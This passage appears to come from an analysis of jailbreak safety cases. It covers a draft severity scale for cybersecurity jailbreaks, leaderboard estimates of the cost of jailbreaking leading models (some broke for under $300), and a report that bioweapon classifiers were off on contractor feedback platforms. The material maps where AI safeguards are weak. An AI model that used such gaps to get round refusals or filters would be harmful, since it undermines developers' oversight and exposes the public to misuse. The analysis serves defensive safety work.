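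Anthropic's draft scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks in cybersecurity scores how far each jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. It lowers the score if only some of the model's outputs work and an expert has to pick them out. Poor answers therefore reduce the severity score, but someone has to check the answers first.

If a safety case can't assume that jailbreaking makes a model's answers worse, it has to rest on the other layers of defense, and making models more capable does little to strengthen those. In a competition described in the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, more capable models were only slightly harder to jailbreak, and the speaker credits most of the progress to developers' effort and investment. That effort varies between developers. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates the cost of finding a jailbreak that works on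 more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. Two of the four leading models withstood every attack, which puts the cost above an estimated $14,000, but the other two broke for under $300. Classifiers blocked most of Zhu and colleagues' jailbreaks, but not every developer could report the same.

Strong classifiers also protect only the traffic they screen. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers didn't run on the platforms where contractors gave feedback on its models, which about 50,000 people could access. An attacker there would have had to get past only the model's own refusals, and wouldn't have needed a disguise that made the answers worse.
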